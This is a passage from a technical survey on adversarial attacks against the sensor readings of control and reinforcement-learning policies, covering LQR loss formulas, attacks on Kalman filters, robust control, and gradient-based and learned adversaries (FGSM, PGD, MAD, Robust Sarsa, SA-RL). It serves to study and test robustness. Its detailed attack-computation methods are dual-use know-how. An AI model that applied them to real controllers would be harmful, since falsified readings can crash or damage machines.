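The published formula makes the mismatch worse because its perturbation can jump. For the cart, the perturbation always puts the full α on the velocity channel and flips sign when ∂V/∂q does. At each flip, the true velocity y₂ would have to jump by 2α, which no finite force can achieve. During training, Lutter and colleagues also scale the perturbation by a Wiener process, a continuous random path that has no derivative at any time, so ξ̇ does not exist as an ordinary function.

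One can also read x as the true state, as in the HJI equation. The controller then knows x exactly, and the adversary changes the physics. With ξ = (0, α), the cart's position changes at the rate v + α while the force stays correct, which is the same as a state disturbance of size α on the position. This disturbance would move the cart even with its motor off, which a false sensor reading cannot do.

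The method may still produce useful controllers, since robustness to state disturbances is valuable in itself and its authors tested it on real pendulums with altered weights. But neither the formula nor those tests show how well a policy withstands false sensor readings.

### The worst false reading for an optimal policy

The derivation below is our own and starts from the direct model, ẋ = a(x) + B(x)π(x + ξ). It assumes that π is smooth and exactly optimal without an adversary. V is the corresponding value function.

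Doya's advantage function gives a way to measure the harm:

A(x, u) = h(x) − g(u) + (a(x) + B(x)u)ᵀ∇V − ρV

The advantage A is zero for the optimal action and negative for any other, and −A is the loss per second from taking that action. The total loss over a discounted run is the discounted integral of these losses, provided the discounted value of the state tends to zero.

Let u = π(x) be the correct action and δ = π(x + ξ) − π(x) the error that the false reading causes. The state is the same in both cases, so only the terms containing the action change:

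loss per second = g(u + δ) − g(u) − (B(x)ᵀ∇V)ᵀδ

For a small action error δ, g(u + δ) is approximately g(u) + ∇g(u)ᵀδ + ½δᵀ∇²g(u)δ. The two terms linear in δ cancel because optimality requires B(x)ᵀ∇V = ∇g(u). The remaining loss is ½δᵀ∇²g(u)δ.

The last step relates the action error to the false reading. Let J = ∂π/∂x be the matrix of the policy's sensitivities, so that δ ≈ Jξ. Then

loss per second ≈ ½ ξᵀ(Jᵀ∇²g J)ξ

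Under the constraint ‖ξ‖₂ ≤ α, the worst ξ points along the eigenvector of Jᵀ∇²g J with the largest eigenvalue, λmax, which is the direction the matrix stretches most. To second order, the loss is ½λmax·α² and doesn't depend on the sign of ξ.

Value is a smooth function of the action and peaks at the optimal one, so the loss from a small change in action grows with the square of that change. Halving α therefore cuts the loss to a quarter, while the published formula predicts a cut to a half. *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (Mania, Tu and Recht, 2019) found a similar effect for controllers designed from an estimated model of a linear system. It showed that the extra cost grows with the square of the error in the model's parameters. An earlier guarantee, for the case where the controller sees the full state, had been linear in that error.

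The matrix Jᵀ∇²g J doesn't contain V, so an adversary that knows the policy's weights and the action cost can compute the worst reading without a value function. This removes one source of error from the attack. When the action is a single number, such as the force on the cart, the worst direction is the one in which the policy's output changes fastest. All directions at right angles to it are harmless to this order, however many sensors there are.

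Limits on the action also affect the loss. Lutter and colleagues choose action costs that keep the action within a range, and one of these costs yields the policy π = tanh(w), where w = B(x)ᵀ∇V. For such a policy the loss becomes ½(1 − π²)(∇w·ξ)². The factor 1 − π² falls from 1 at w = 0 to about 0.01 at w = 3. A small perturbation therefore does little harm when the action is already near its limit, unless w changes very steeply there.

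### Both formulas applied to the cart

The cart is a double integrator, since the force determines the acceleration and two integrations give the position. Its matrices are

A = [[0, 1], [0, 0]], B = [[0], [1]], Q = I, R = 1

where each inner bracket is a row, and the motion is ẋ = Ax + Bu. Q weights the state and R the action in the reward −(xᵀQx + Ru²). Course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare set up the same problem with adjustable weights on position and velocity.

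The optimal value is V = −xᵀPx, where P solves the Riccati equation AᵀP + PA − PBR⁻¹BᵀP + Q = 0. The solution is

P = [[√3, 1], [1, √3]]

and the policy is u = −Kx with K = R⁻¹BᵀP = [1, √3].

Take the cart at rest one metre to the right of the mark, x = (1, 0). The gradient of V there is (−2√3, −2). The published formula needs z = Aᵀ∇V = (0, −2√3), since B is constant, and gives

ξ = (0, α)

The worst perturbation doesn't change the position reading and puts all its energy into the velocity reading. Strictly, the formula uses the value function of the game with the adversary, but the direction is the same as long as that value also falls when the cart moves further out.

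For the direct model, J = −[1, √3] and ∇²g = 2. The matrix Jᵀ∇²g J is [[2, 2√3], [2√3, 6]], with eigenvalues 8 and 0. Its top eigenvector gives

ξ = ±α(1/2, √3/2)

and a loss of 4α² per second. Here the formula is exact for errors of any size, because the policy is linear and the action cost is quadratic.

At α = 0.1 this is the perturbation of 0.05 m and 0.087 m/s from the previous section, and a short calculation confirms its loss. The correct force is −1, which gives a reward rate of −2 while the value rises at 2, so the advantage is zero. The false reading (1.05, 0.087) changes the force to −1.2. The reward rate falls to −2.44 and the value rises at 2.40, which leaves a loss of 0.04 per second. If the perturbation has the opposite sign, the force is −0.8, the reward rate is −1.64 and the value rises at 1.60, so the loss is again 0.04 per second.

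The table compares three perturbations of norm 0.1 in the two models, using the value function without an adversary:

| Perturbation (position, velocity) | Loss per second if ξ shifts the dynamics | Loss per second if ξ falsifies the reading |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0.1), the published answer | 0.346 | 0.03 |
| (0.05, 0.087), the direct answer | 0.300 | 0.04 |
| (−0.05, −0.087), its opposite | −0.300 (a gain) | 0.04 |

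When applied to the sensors, the published perturbation does three quarters of the greatest possible harm, so an engineer who tested this cart with it would underestimate the worst case. Using the loss from the shifted dynamics instead would overestimate the worst case almost ninefold.

An amplitude bound changes the direct answer as well. Within a box of half-width ε, the worst reading is ±(ε, ε), and the loss is (1 + √3)²ε², or about 7.5ε². This lies between the loss for the largest ball inside the box, 4ε², and the loss for the smallest ball containing it, 8ε².

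The reward also affects which sensor is most vulnerable. If the position weight rises from 1 to 16, the gains become K = [4, 3]. The worst direction is then (0.8, 0.6), mostly a position error, and the loss grows to 25α². The published formula still gives (0, α) at this state, because the drift hasn't changed.

### Learned policies that are not optimal

Training rarely produces an exactly optimal policy, and the first-order terms then no longer cancel. Let V now be the value function of the policy actually in use, and define the mismatch

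e = B(x)ᵀ∇V − ∇g(π(x))

It is zero for an optimal policy. Otherwise it shows in which direction a small change of action would raise the reward. The loss from a false reading becomes

loss per second ≈ −eᵀJξ + ½ ξᵀ(Jᵀ∇²g J)ξ

plus a further second-order term if the policy is curved. For small enough α the first term dominates, and the worst perturbation is ξ = −α Jᵀe/‖Jᵀe‖₂. This has the same form as the published formula, with Jᵀe in place of z. The sign now matters: the adversary makes an existing mistake worse, while the opposite error would partly correct it.

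A policy can be close to optimal in reward and still have a substantial first-order term. Consider u = −1.2q − 1.8v for the cart. Solving for its value function gives V = −1.761 at x = (1, 0), only 1.7% worse than the optimal −1.732. The policy pushes slightly too hard there, with e = 0.367. Its worst perturbation is α(0.555, 0.832), which makes the cart appear further out and moving away, so the policy pushes harder still. The loss is 0.793α + 4.68α² per second:

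| α | Loss per second, optimal policy | Loss per second, near-optimal policy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0004 | 0.0084 | 21 |
| 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.126 | 3.2 |
| 1 | 4 | 5.47 | 1.4 |

At α = 0.1, the opposite perturbation would raise the reward by about 0.03 per second, because it makes the policy push less hard.

The first-order term depends on the state. For this policy, e is proportional to the state, so the first-order term vanishes at the mark and only the second-order loss of 4.68α² remains. An attack that looks powerful at the start of a run may therefore become much weaker once the cart has settled. Nominal performance also doesn't show how large the term is, since a 1.7% shortfall in reward was enough to triple the momentary loss at α = 0.1.

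In practice an attacker must estimate e from a learned value function V, and both the level and the gradient of the estimate must be accurate. If V is wrong, the attacker may infer a first-order term that doesn't exist, or get the term's sign wrong and help the controller. The quadratic term is safer to estimate because it depends only on the policy and the action cost.

### Policies that switch abruptly

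The calculation also fails where the policy has no derivative. Doya shows that when the action is limited and carries no penalty, the result is bang-bang control, in which the controller always pushes with full force umax in one direction or the other. The sign of w = B(x)ᵀ∇V sets the direction, and if a false reading reverses it, the loss per second is 2umax|w|.

A reading error of size α can do this only near the switching line, where |w| is at most about α‖∇w‖₂ if w varies smoothly. The greatest loss is then about 2umax‖∇w‖₂·α. This loss is proportional to α even though the policy is optimal, but it occurs only in a band around the line, and the band's width is also proportional to α. The total loss over a run depends on how long the machine stays in the band. A controller that holds a pendulum upright may spend most of its time there.

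This case matters for robust training because the policies that Lutter and colleagues trained against adversaries came close to bang-bang control. Such a policy corrects deviations strongly, but near its switching line a small sensor error can reverse a large force.

Some tasks have no continuous solution. In Sontag's first example, a dog must get round an obstacle to reach a cat. At some position the dog must switch from going left to going right, and near that position a tiny error in its estimate of where it is can reverse the choice. Sontag's second example is a shopping cart that can roll and turn but not slide sideways. No continuous feedback rule that depends only on the state can steer the cart to a chosen resting position. Unlike continuous feedback, discontinuous feedback may fail under arbitrarily small measurement errors. Near a position where the choice switches, an adversary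 could stop the machine from ever committing to one direction by repeatedly moving the reading from one side of that position to the other.

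## Exact answers for linear controllers and filters

For a linear machine under its optimal linear controller, the linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), an exact formula gives the loss from false readings over a whole run. The loss depends only on the noise's energy and direction, so the adversary gains nothing by timing the noise. The cart's optimal policy is an example of LQR. LQR also works for nonlinear machines near a target state, where a linear approximation is accurate. DFKI's *Linear Quadratic Regulator (LQR)* uses it this way to hold a double pendulum upright.

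### The loss over a whole run

The matrices A, B, Q, R, P and K have the same meaning as for the cart, and cost is the negative of reward. For any action u, the Riccati equation for P lets us complete the square:

xᵀQx + uᵀRu = −d/dt(xᵀPx) + (u + Kx)ᵀR(u + Kx)

The last term is the penalty for departing from the optimal action. Integrating from 0 to T gives

cost up to T = x(0)ᵀPx(0) − x(T)ᵀPx(T) + ∫(u + Kx)ᵀR(u + Kx) dt

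*Underactuated Robotics* proves the general form of this identity, which also covers nonlinear systems.

Under false readings the action is u = −K(x + ξ), so u + Kx = −Kξ. If the noise has finite energy, the controller eventually brings the machine back to its target and x(T)ᵀPx(T) tends to zero. This leaves

extra cost = ∫ ξᵀKᵀRKξ dt

The extra cost does not depend on the machine's state, either at the start or when the noise arrives. If the integral of ‖ξ‖₂² is at most E, the worst extra cost is E times the largest eigenvalue of KᵀRK. The adversary achieves this by keeping ξ along the corresponding eigenvector.

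For the cart, the worst direction and its cost of 4 are the ones already found for a single moment. The formula also gives the cost of other noise:

| Noise (position, velocity) | Extra cost per unit of energy |
|---|---|
| Along (1/2, √3/2), the worst direction | 4 |
| Random, equally strong in every direction | 2 on average |
| Along (√3/2, −1/2) | 0 |

In the last row, the cart appears further out but moving inwards, and the effects of these two errors on the force cancel. Noise with an energy budget of E = 0.1 adds at most 0.4 to the control cost. For comparison, the control cost of bringing the cart in from one metre is 1.73.

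The total loss per unit of error energy is the same at every frequency, and timing changes only how that loss is divided among position, speed and force. A long constant error holds the cart in the wrong place, while a very short burst mostly wastes force. If the error oscillates at ω radians per second, force accounts for ω⁴/(1 + ω² + ω⁴) of the loss, and position and speed account for the rest.

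Two common features of reinforcement learning break this rule. Discounting makes early losses count for more, so the adversary should attack early. A run that stops at a fixed time T keeps the term −x(T)ᵀPx(T), because it ends before the remaining deviation from the target has added its full loss. Noise just before the end therefore adds less to the total loss.

A controller that acts in discrete steps needs the weight R + BᵀPB in place of R, where BᵀPB accounts for how far a wrong action moves the state before the next correction. *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Linear-Quadratic Control* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) uses the same weight to compare an arbitrary gain with the optimal one.

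### Gains that are not optimal

With any other gain, the frequency of the noise matters. The H∞ norm is the largest factor by which a system can amplify the norm of a signal, over all input signals of finite energy. For a stable linear system, it equals the amplification at the worst frequency. Here the input is the sensor noise, and the output combines the state and the action, weighted by Q and R so that the output's energy equals the cost. If the machine starts at rest at its target, the worst extra cost is therefore E times the square of the H∞ norm.

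The table compares three controllers for the cart, with the noise in the worst direction for each:

| Gain on position and velocity | Cost per unit of energy, long constant error | Cost per unit of energy, worst frequency |
|---|---|---|
| [1, √3], optimal | 4 | 4 at every frequency |
| [1.2, 1.8], near-optimal | 3.25 | 4.74 at 2.5 radians per second |
| [1, 0.2], weak braking | 1.04 | 78 at 1 radian per second |

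The third controller brakes so weakly that the cart swings back and forth around the mark, and noise with the same period, about 6.3 seconds, makes the swings grow. A reading error of norm 1 changes this controller's force by at most 1.02, compared with 2 for the optimal controller. It would therefore look safer in a test that measures how much the action changes at one moment, even though its worst case is almost 20 times as bad.

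Timing also matters if the machine starts away from its target. The noise then interacts with the machine's motion towards the target, which adds a term proportional to √E to the harm. For the near-optimal controller starting one metre from the target, the harm from a budget of E = 0.001 can reach about 0.026, compared with 0.004 for the optimal controller. To do this much harm, the adversary must use most of its energy in the first few seconds, while the cart is still far from the target.

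An analysis can penalize the adversary for each unit of energy instead of fixing a budget. *Deception Against Data-Driven Linear-Quadratic Control* (2025) does this for an attacker who pushes on the machine directly. A Riccati equation gives the best attack, but only if the penalty per unit is above a threshold. Below the threshold, each unit of energy adds more damage than penalty, so the attacker always gains by using more. For false readings, the threshold is the squared H∞ norm, which is 4 for the cart under optimal control.

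These results need a limit on total energy. In an example from *Antagonistic Control* (2026), an attack on a linear system can push the state at most 19.7 from its intended value if the attack signal has finite energy and eventually stops. If the attack can continue forever, with finite energy only over each finite interval, the deviation has no limit. Likewise, an instantaneous bound α on an endless run can limit the rate of loss but not the total loss.

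### Attacking a filter

So far the sensors have measured the whole state. Many machines measure only part of it, such as a cart's position but not its velocity, and must estimate the rest. They usually do this with a Kalman filter, which combines past readings with a model of the motion. When the noise is Gaussian and the model is right, the filter's estimates have the smallest possible mean squared error.

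In *Adversarial Tradeoffs in Robust State Estimation*, Zhang, Lee and colleagues (2021) stack all N + 1 of a filter's measurements into one vector Y. An adversary adds a vector δ with ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε, which is an episode energy budget of E = ε². The adversary knows the true state and the entire record, including future noise, so it is stronger than any attacker working in real time.

The filter's estimate is LY for some matrix L. The worst δ follows in four steps:

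1. Without the attack, the estimate is wrong by b = x − LY. With it, the error becomes b − Lδ, and the adversary wants this to be as long as possible.
2. The singular value decomposition of L finds perpendicular patterns vᵢ in the record. The filter multiplies each pattern by a factor σᵢ and turns it into an error in direction uᵢ.
3. The KKT conditions give the amount of each pattern in the attack: −σᵢ(uᵢᵀb)/(λ − σᵢ²). Here λ is the price of energy and must be at least the largest σᵢ².
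4. A one-dimensional search finds the λ at which the attack uses exactly its energy ε².

The answer is exact for noise of any size. The decomposition depends only on the filter, so a new record requires only a new search for λ. The attack therefore takes little enough compute to use inside training.

If b has no component along the most amplified direction, step 4 may have no solution. The adversary then puts its remaining energy into that direction, with either sign. The published algorithm omits the condition on b, so it applies this rule too widely. For example, if L = 1, b = 1 and ε = 0.5, the worst squared error is 1.5² = 2.25, but the algorithm as printed allows either sign, and the wrong one gives 0.5² = 0.25. Anyone implementing the algorithm should add the check on b.

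The harm also grows differently from the harm to an optimal controller. Zhang, Lee and colleagues prove that the expected squared error rises by 2ε times the average length of Lᵀb, where b is the error already caused by random noise, plus a term of order ε². For small ε the rise is proportional to ε, even though the Kalman filter is optimal, because an adversary who knows b can push in the same direction.

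A filter that estimates one quantity from one reading shows the size of this effect. If the quantity has variance 1 and the sensor noise has variance 0.1, the optimal filter multiplies the reading by 0.909 and has a mean squared error of 0.091. An adversary with ε = 0.1, about a third of the noise's standard deviation, raises the error to 0.143. Without knowing b when choosing δ, the adversary could raise the error only to 0.099, so most of the harm comes from what it knows about the random noise.

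### Observability and the price of accuracy

How vulnerable a filter is depends on observability, which describes how clearly the state shows up in the readings. The observability gramian is the matrix

W = Σ (Aᵗ)ᵀCᵀCAᵗ

where A moves the state forward one step, C selects what the sensors measure and the sum runs over the steps. For a starting state x, the number xᵀWx is the total energy of the readings it produces without noise. If W has a small eigenvalue, two quite different states produce almost the same readings. To tell them apart, the filter has to amplify small differences, and it amplifies the adversary's noise along with them.

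The cart illustrates this when only its position is measured, every ρ seconds. At 1 m/s, successive readings then differ by only ρ metres. Over six readings, the smallest eigenvalue of W is 0.16 at ρ = 0.1 and 1.9 at ρ = √10. Zhang, Lee and colleagues estimated the cart's starting state, with ε = 0.5, using the ordinary estimator and one optimised against the attack. The optimised estimator had a much smaller error under attack when observability was low, but its advantage shrank as ρ increased.

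The robust estimator is less accurate when no adversary is present, because it reacts less to its readings. On a second family of systems, the researchers lowered the smallest eigenvalue of W from 1.22 to 0.58. Errors rose with and without an attack, and the tradeoff between accuracy and robustness became more severe. A neural network with two layers of ten neurons did no better than a linear estimator. Its error under attack may be higher than measured, because the researchers used an approximate search that can miss the worst δ.

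They also tested a slow sensor drift that was not designed to do harm, adding a sine wave with an amplitude of 1 and a period of ten steps to the readings. The robust filter did much better than the Kalman and H∞ filters, and slightly better than a compromise between the two. They had designed it for ε = 0.75, or an energy of 0.56 over its ten-step horizon, while the drift has an energy of 5 over ten steps. The filter therefore helped well beyond the energy it was designed for, though a sine wave is far from the worst signal of that energy.

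*Peak Bounds for the Estimation Error under Sensor Attacks* (2026) studies an attacker who replaces the filter's correction signal, the difference between the actual and predicted readings. The estimation error can stay bounded only if the machine is stable without control, so no filter can protect the estimate for an upright pendulum. The paper bounds each signal's peak rather than its energy, and its sufficient condition for robustness suggests that the attack detector must accept some false alarms.

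### Robust control with an energy budget

The same trade-off appears in control. Lee and colleagues studied a linear system disturbed by both random noise and an adversary with limited average energy per step. The task reduces to the classical H∞ problem without the random noise, and to ordinary LQR without the adversary. Their adversary perturbs the state, not the sensor readings, so their numbers do not apply directly to sensor noise.

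The solution penalizes the adversary by γ² per unit of energy. For each value of γ, a Riccati equation gives both the best controller and the worst disturbance, which is a linear function of the state and the current random noise. A binary search then finds the γ at which the disturbance uses exactly the allowed energy. Unlike the ordinary LQR controller, this controller depends on the strength of the random noise.

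The robust controller performs worse than the ordinary one when there is no adversary. Lee and colleagues prove that this gap shrinks as 1/γ⁴ when γ is large, meaning the adversary is weak. Their upper bound on the gap grows when the motor can hardly move the state in some direction (poor controllability). Their lower bound grows when disturbances can easily move the machine under its ordinary controller.

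A year later, the same group studied partial measurements in *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Control and Estimation* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). Here the adversary can disturb both the state and the readings within one energy budget. Without an adversary, an engineer can design the filter and the controller separately. With one, the two designs depend on each other, because the best attack depends on both the current estimation error and how much that error will worsen performance later. The researchers solve the resulting coupled equations by improving one set of unknowns at a time, which works well in practice but has no proof of convergence.

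One test of the method used a discrete version of the cart that measures only position, with an average adversarial energy of 0.1 per step. When the step parameter ρ was small, velocity had little effect on position, so the cart was hard to steer and to observe. These two weaknesses compounded each other, and the trade-off was most severe when the controller faced both.

In another test, the controller balanced a pole on a cart using a camera that watched one point on the pole. Lower points give less information about the angle, and they made the trade-off worse. In simulations with the full nonlinear equations, the robust controller had a clearly lower cost than the standard one. These simulations contained only weak random noise on the force and no attack, so they show that the robust design can handle errors in the linear model but do not measure its protection against false readings.

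The proved bounds are more useful for identifying which factors matter than for predicting the size of a loss. In a one-dimensional filtering example with γ = 4, the lower bound closely followed the true loss of accuracy, but the upper bound was several orders of magnitude too high.

### Neural policies in a linear loop

A neural policy has no single gain matrix K, but one can bound how strongly it reacts. Suppose the norm of its action is at most γ times the norm of its reading, and the machine amplifies actions into readings by at most a factor of g, its H∞ norm. A disturbance in the reading passes through the network and the machine, then back into the reading. If γg < 1, which is called the small-gain condition, the disturbance shrinks on every trip, and the total is at most 1/(1 − γg) times the initial disturbance. Wang, Weng and Daniel (2019), in *Verification of Neural Network Control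 Policy Under Persistent Adversarial Perturbation*, give versions for amplitude and energy that also allow for errors in the machine's model.

The condition fails for the cart on its own, because a constant force moves it ever further away, which makes g infinite. For such machines, Wang and colleagues split the policy into a linear part, which stabilises the machine, and a remainder. If the linear part is the cart's optimal controller, g falls to 1. The loop is then stable for any remainder whose gain γ₀ is below 1.

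The completed square holds for any action, so it also gives a bound on the cost. If the cart starts at rest at the mark, the extra cost is at most

(2 + 3γ₀/(1 − γ₀))² E

At γ₀ = 0 this bound equals the exact value, 4E. It rises to 5.4E at γ₀ = 0.1 and to 25E at γ₀ = 0.5. A neural policy close to the optimal linear one therefore has a guarantee almost as good, but it weakens quickly as the difference between the two policies grows.

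When the motors have limited force, a policy applies far less force than the linear controller would for very large readings, and γ₀ approaches 2 for the cart. The condition can then hold only within some region, so a proof must also show that the readings never leave it. An amplitude bound helps because it caps the error in every reading, whereas an energy budget in continuous time allows spikes of any height if they are short enough.

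Wang and colleagues tested their methods under an amplitude bound. They trained a small PPO network to balance a pole on a cart and attacked only the reading of the pole's angle, so the amplitude bound also limits the noise's energy at each instant. On a linear model of the cart and pole, the small-gain condition could guarantee safety only for errors up to 0.014 degrees. A second method computes the range of actions the network can produce for a given range of readings. It guaranteed that the pole would stay within 0.7 degrees for errors 5.3 times as large, about 0.074 degrees.

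They also built an attack that excites the loop's resonance, the effect that made the weakly braked cart fragile. Using errors of 0.07 degrees, it tilted the pole by 0.44 degrees within 2,500 steps, with a total energy of about 12 square degrees. Random noise with the same bound never tilted the pole by more than 0.073 degrees in a million steps. The worst case for this bound must therefore lie between 0.44 and 0.7 degrees, and random testing would have underestimated it by a factor of at least six.

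An engineer can also build a limit on the gain into the network. In *On Robust Reinforcement Learning with Lipschitz-Bounded Policy Networks*, Barbara, Wang and Manchester (2024) used layers that guarantee a Lipschitz bound, meaning that the action changes by at most γ times the norm of any change in the reading. They trained policies to swing up a pendulum and attacked them with ‖ξ‖₂ ≤ 0.11 at each of 200 steps, a total energy of at most about 2.4. Under attack, an ordinary network could not keep the pendulum upright, but a network with γ = 4 kept it upright with only slight swaying. Without an attack, the γ = 4 network's reward was −157, compared with −153 for the ordinary network. Performance suffered with γ = 3, probably because the best policy for this task switches abruptly and a very smooth network cannot imitate it. These results are experimental and do not certify robustness. The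 weakly braked cart shows why a Lipschitz bound alone does not make a loop robust.

*Enforcing Robust Control Guarantees within Neural Network Policies* (Donti, Roderick and colleagues, 2020) describes a method that corrects the network's action instead. At each state, the method computes the set of actions that keep the machine stable under the worst permitted disturbance, then replaces the network's choice with the nearest action in that set. It covers H∞ problems, and the policies remained stable in tests where ordinary reinforcement learning often failed. However, the set depends on the true state, so an adversary that falsifies the sensor reading makes the method compute the set for the wrong state. The stability guarantee therefore does not cover sensor noise unless the engineer enlarges the permitted disturbance to include the resulting errors in the action.

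## Computing attacks on neural-network policies

For most machines controlled by a neural-network policy, no formula gives the worst perturbation. But an attacker who has the policy's weights can search for it, because the software that trains a network can also compute how any score depends on the readings. The attacker needs a score L(ξ) to increase and a rule that keeps the perturbation ξ within the energy limit ‖ξ‖₂ ≤ α.

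### Gradient steps in the energy ball

The cheapest attack takes a single step. It computes the gradient g of L at ξ = 0 and spends the whole allowance in that direction:

ξ = α g/‖g‖₂

Under an amplitude bound, the same reasoning gives FGSM, ξᵢ = ε sign(gᵢ). The two formulas are easy to mix up. *State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Duan and colleagues, 2025) adapts FGSM to the ℓ2 norm by replacing ε with ε/‖g‖₂. This works only if one also drops the sign function; otherwise the perturbation has an ℓ2 norm of ε√n/‖g‖₂, which can be far from ε.

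A network's response bends as ξ grows, so the gradient at ξ = 0 may be misleading further out. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several shorter steps of length η and computes a new gradient gₖ before each:

v = ξₖ + η gₖ/‖gₖ‖₂

ξₖ₊₁ = v · min(1, α/‖v‖₂)

The second line projects v onto the ball. It leaves v unchanged if v is inside the ball, and otherwise shrinks it to norm α without changing its direction. For a box, the projection instead clips each channel to ±ε. Code written for an amplitude bound therefore needs a different step and a different projection before it can test an energy limit.

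Computing an attack with ten steps instead of one does not always make it stronger. Qiaoben and colleagues attacked game-playing policies under an ℓ2 limit, using a method described below. Going from one step to ten lowered a DQN policy's score under attack in BeamRider from 308 to 6.6, but raised another policy's score in Qbert from 47 to 301.

### Changing the action or lowering the value

The choice of L matters more than the number of steps. In 2020, Zhang and colleagues proposed the maximal action difference (MAD) attack, which makes the policy's action distribution change as much as possible. When the policy draws its actions from a Gaussian with mean π(s) and covariance Σ, the score is

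L(ξ) = (π(s + ξ) − π(s))ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (π(s + ξ) − π(s))

This needs only the policy. However, the search begins at ξ = 0, where L is zero, and L is positive around that point, so the gradient there is zero and the one-step formula is undefined. To avoid this, the search can start from a small random ξ or add random noise to every step, as stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics does.

A random start is enough for the cart. With its optimal policy, L is proportional to (ξ₁ + √3·ξ₂)², so the gradient at almost any starting point lies along ±(1, √3). One step from (0.001, 0) with η = α = 0.1, followed by projection, gives about (0.051, 0.086), very close to the worst perturbation of (0.05, 0.087). For several motors, MAD finds the worst direction for an optimal policy only if Σ⁻¹ weights the motors the same way as the action cost does.

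MAD doesn't measure whether the new action is worse. For the near-optimal cart policy, two opposite perturbations along the worst direction change the force by the same amount, so they have the same MAD score, although one lowers the reward and the other can raise it.

The alternative is to use a critic, a network that estimates future reward. The most useful kind estimates Q(s, a), the total reward expected after taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. The attack minimises

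Q(s, π(s + ξ))

The first argument must stay at the true state s, because the machine moves from that state. Zhang and colleagues found that an earlier version of this attack put the false state in both places, and that the corrected version worked better.

An inaccurate critic gives an attacker wrong directions. Even a perfect critic gives no direction if the policy is smooth and optimal, because small perturbations then cause no first-order loss. A zero gradient is likely with DDPG, which trains the policy to maximize the same critic that an attacker might use.

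PPO trains only a critic for V, the value of a state. An attacker can look for the reading with the lowest V, but this finds a state that would be bad if it were real, and the policy may respond to it sensibly. For example, when the cart is one metre out and moving inwards at 0.87 m/s, V falls fastest in the direction (√3/2, −1/2). An error in this direction leaves the cart's force unchanged, so a one-step attack on V would do no harm.

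The same weakness appears in experiments. On Walker2d, with an amplitude bound of ε = 0.05, the attack on V lowered a PPO policy's reward only from 4,620 to 4,589. On Humanoid, with ε = 0.075, the policy scored 5,495 under attack and 5,271 without it, a difference well within the variation between runs.

Zhang and colleagues therefore trained a new critic for the attack, which they called Robust Sarsa (RS). They ran the fixed policy and fitted Q to the rewards it collected. They also penalised the critic for large changes in Q when the action changed slightly, because such changes make its gradients unreliable. The same Walker2d policy earned a reward of 4,469 under MAD and only 914 under RS. The large changes in the action under MAD had evidently done little harm, while the changes RS caused made the robot fail.

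### The adversary's own decision process

All of these attacks treat each reading separately. To define the worst attack on a whole run, Zhang and colleagues used the SA-MDP, which consists of the states, the actions, the reward R, the transition probabilities p(s′|s, a), the discount factor γ, and a perturbation set B(s) for every state s. The adversary is a rule ν that gives the policy a reading ν(s) from B(s). Under an instantaneous energy bound, B(s) is the set of all readings ŝ with ‖ŝ − s‖₂ ≤ α.

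For a fixed policy π, the value under the optimal adversary satisfies

V(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a|ŝ) Σₛ′ p(s′|s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

As in the attack loop, the policy reads ŝ, but the reward and the next state depend on s. Repeatedly applying the right-hand side to any initial guess for V converges to the solution, because each application multiplies the largest error by at most γ. At γ = 0.99, about 460 applications are enough to reduce the error to 1% of its original size.

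This equation has the form of an ordinary Markov decision process in which the adversary is the one making decisions:

| | Controller's process | Adversary's process |
|---|---|---|
| State | true state s | true state s |
| Choice | action a | false reading ŝ in B(s) |
| Reward | R | −R |
| Next state | follows from a | the policy picks a from ŝ, and the next state follows from a |

The policy is part of the adversary's environment, so the known results about ordinary decision processes apply to the adversary's problem. Under the usual mild conditions, there is an optimal adversary that is deterministic and depends only on the current state. Any reinforcement-learning algorithm can be used to search for it.

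The result holds for a fixed policy without memory. If the policy stores earlier readings in memory, the adversary's state must include that memory. Choosing the controller's policy is harder. Zhang and colleagues constructed an SA-MDP in which some randomized policies beat every deterministic one, and in which no policy is best in every state.

### A greedy attack that misses the worst case

In a small example of our own, a delivery robot reaches a junction, where it should drive straight on and earn a reward of 10. Within the energy limit, the adversary can present either of two false readings. The first makes the robot stop permanently, for a reward of 6. The second makes it turn into a passage beside a staircase. If the next reading is correct, the robot backs out and earns 8, but another false reading sends it down the stairs for a reward of 0.

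| Reading at the junction | Robot's action | Reward if the attack then ends | Reward if the attack goes on |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | drives on | 10 | 10 |
| First false reading | stops | 6 | 6 |
| Second false reading | turns off | 8 | 0 |

A critic trained on the robot's normal runs estimates the third column. An attack that minimises this estimate stops the robot and leaves a reward of 6. Solving the equation for V backwards from the end gives the passage a value of min(8, 0) = 0 under attack, so the junction has a value of min(10, 6, 0) = 0. The optimal adversary accepts a smaller immediate reduction in the robot's reward to bring it to a place where the next false reading does more damage.

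*Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) computes a policy for a small grid exactly, without a neural network, and lets an adversary shift the observed position by one cell. Without an attack, the policy goes straight to its goal, but the optimal adversary makes it run into a trap repeatedly. The paper gives the resulting reward as minus infinity, although with a discount factor of 0.9 and a penalty of 1 per encounter, the loss cannot exceed 10 plus the goal's reward of 1. The example still shows that a policy can be fragile for reasons other than errors in a neural network.

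The timing of errors can matter as much as their route. The weakly braked cart is most vulnerable to errors that change sign in step with its swings, but an attack based only on the present moment doesn't optimize for that timing.

### Adversaries that learn

The 2021 paper turned the theorem into an attack, which later work calls SA-RL. A second neural network plays the adversary, and its training repeats five steps:

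1. The adversary's network reads the true state s and proposes a change Δ.
2. The attack projects s + Δ onto the perturbation set. For an energy ball, this shrinks Δ to norm α if it is longer.
3. The fixed policy acts on the altered reading.
4. The adversary receives the negative of the policy's reward.
5. After a batch of such steps, PPO adjusts the adversary's network.

The learned adversary doesn't need the policy's weights or gradients, so flat gradients in the policy don't stop it. It needs many practice runs against the policy, on the real machine or in a simulator. It made the simulated robots Ant and HalfCheetah run backwards, while older attacks left them almost standing still.

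This has since become a standard way to test a policy. *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) uses a one-step critic attack during training but evaluates each finished policy against adversaries trained to beat it.

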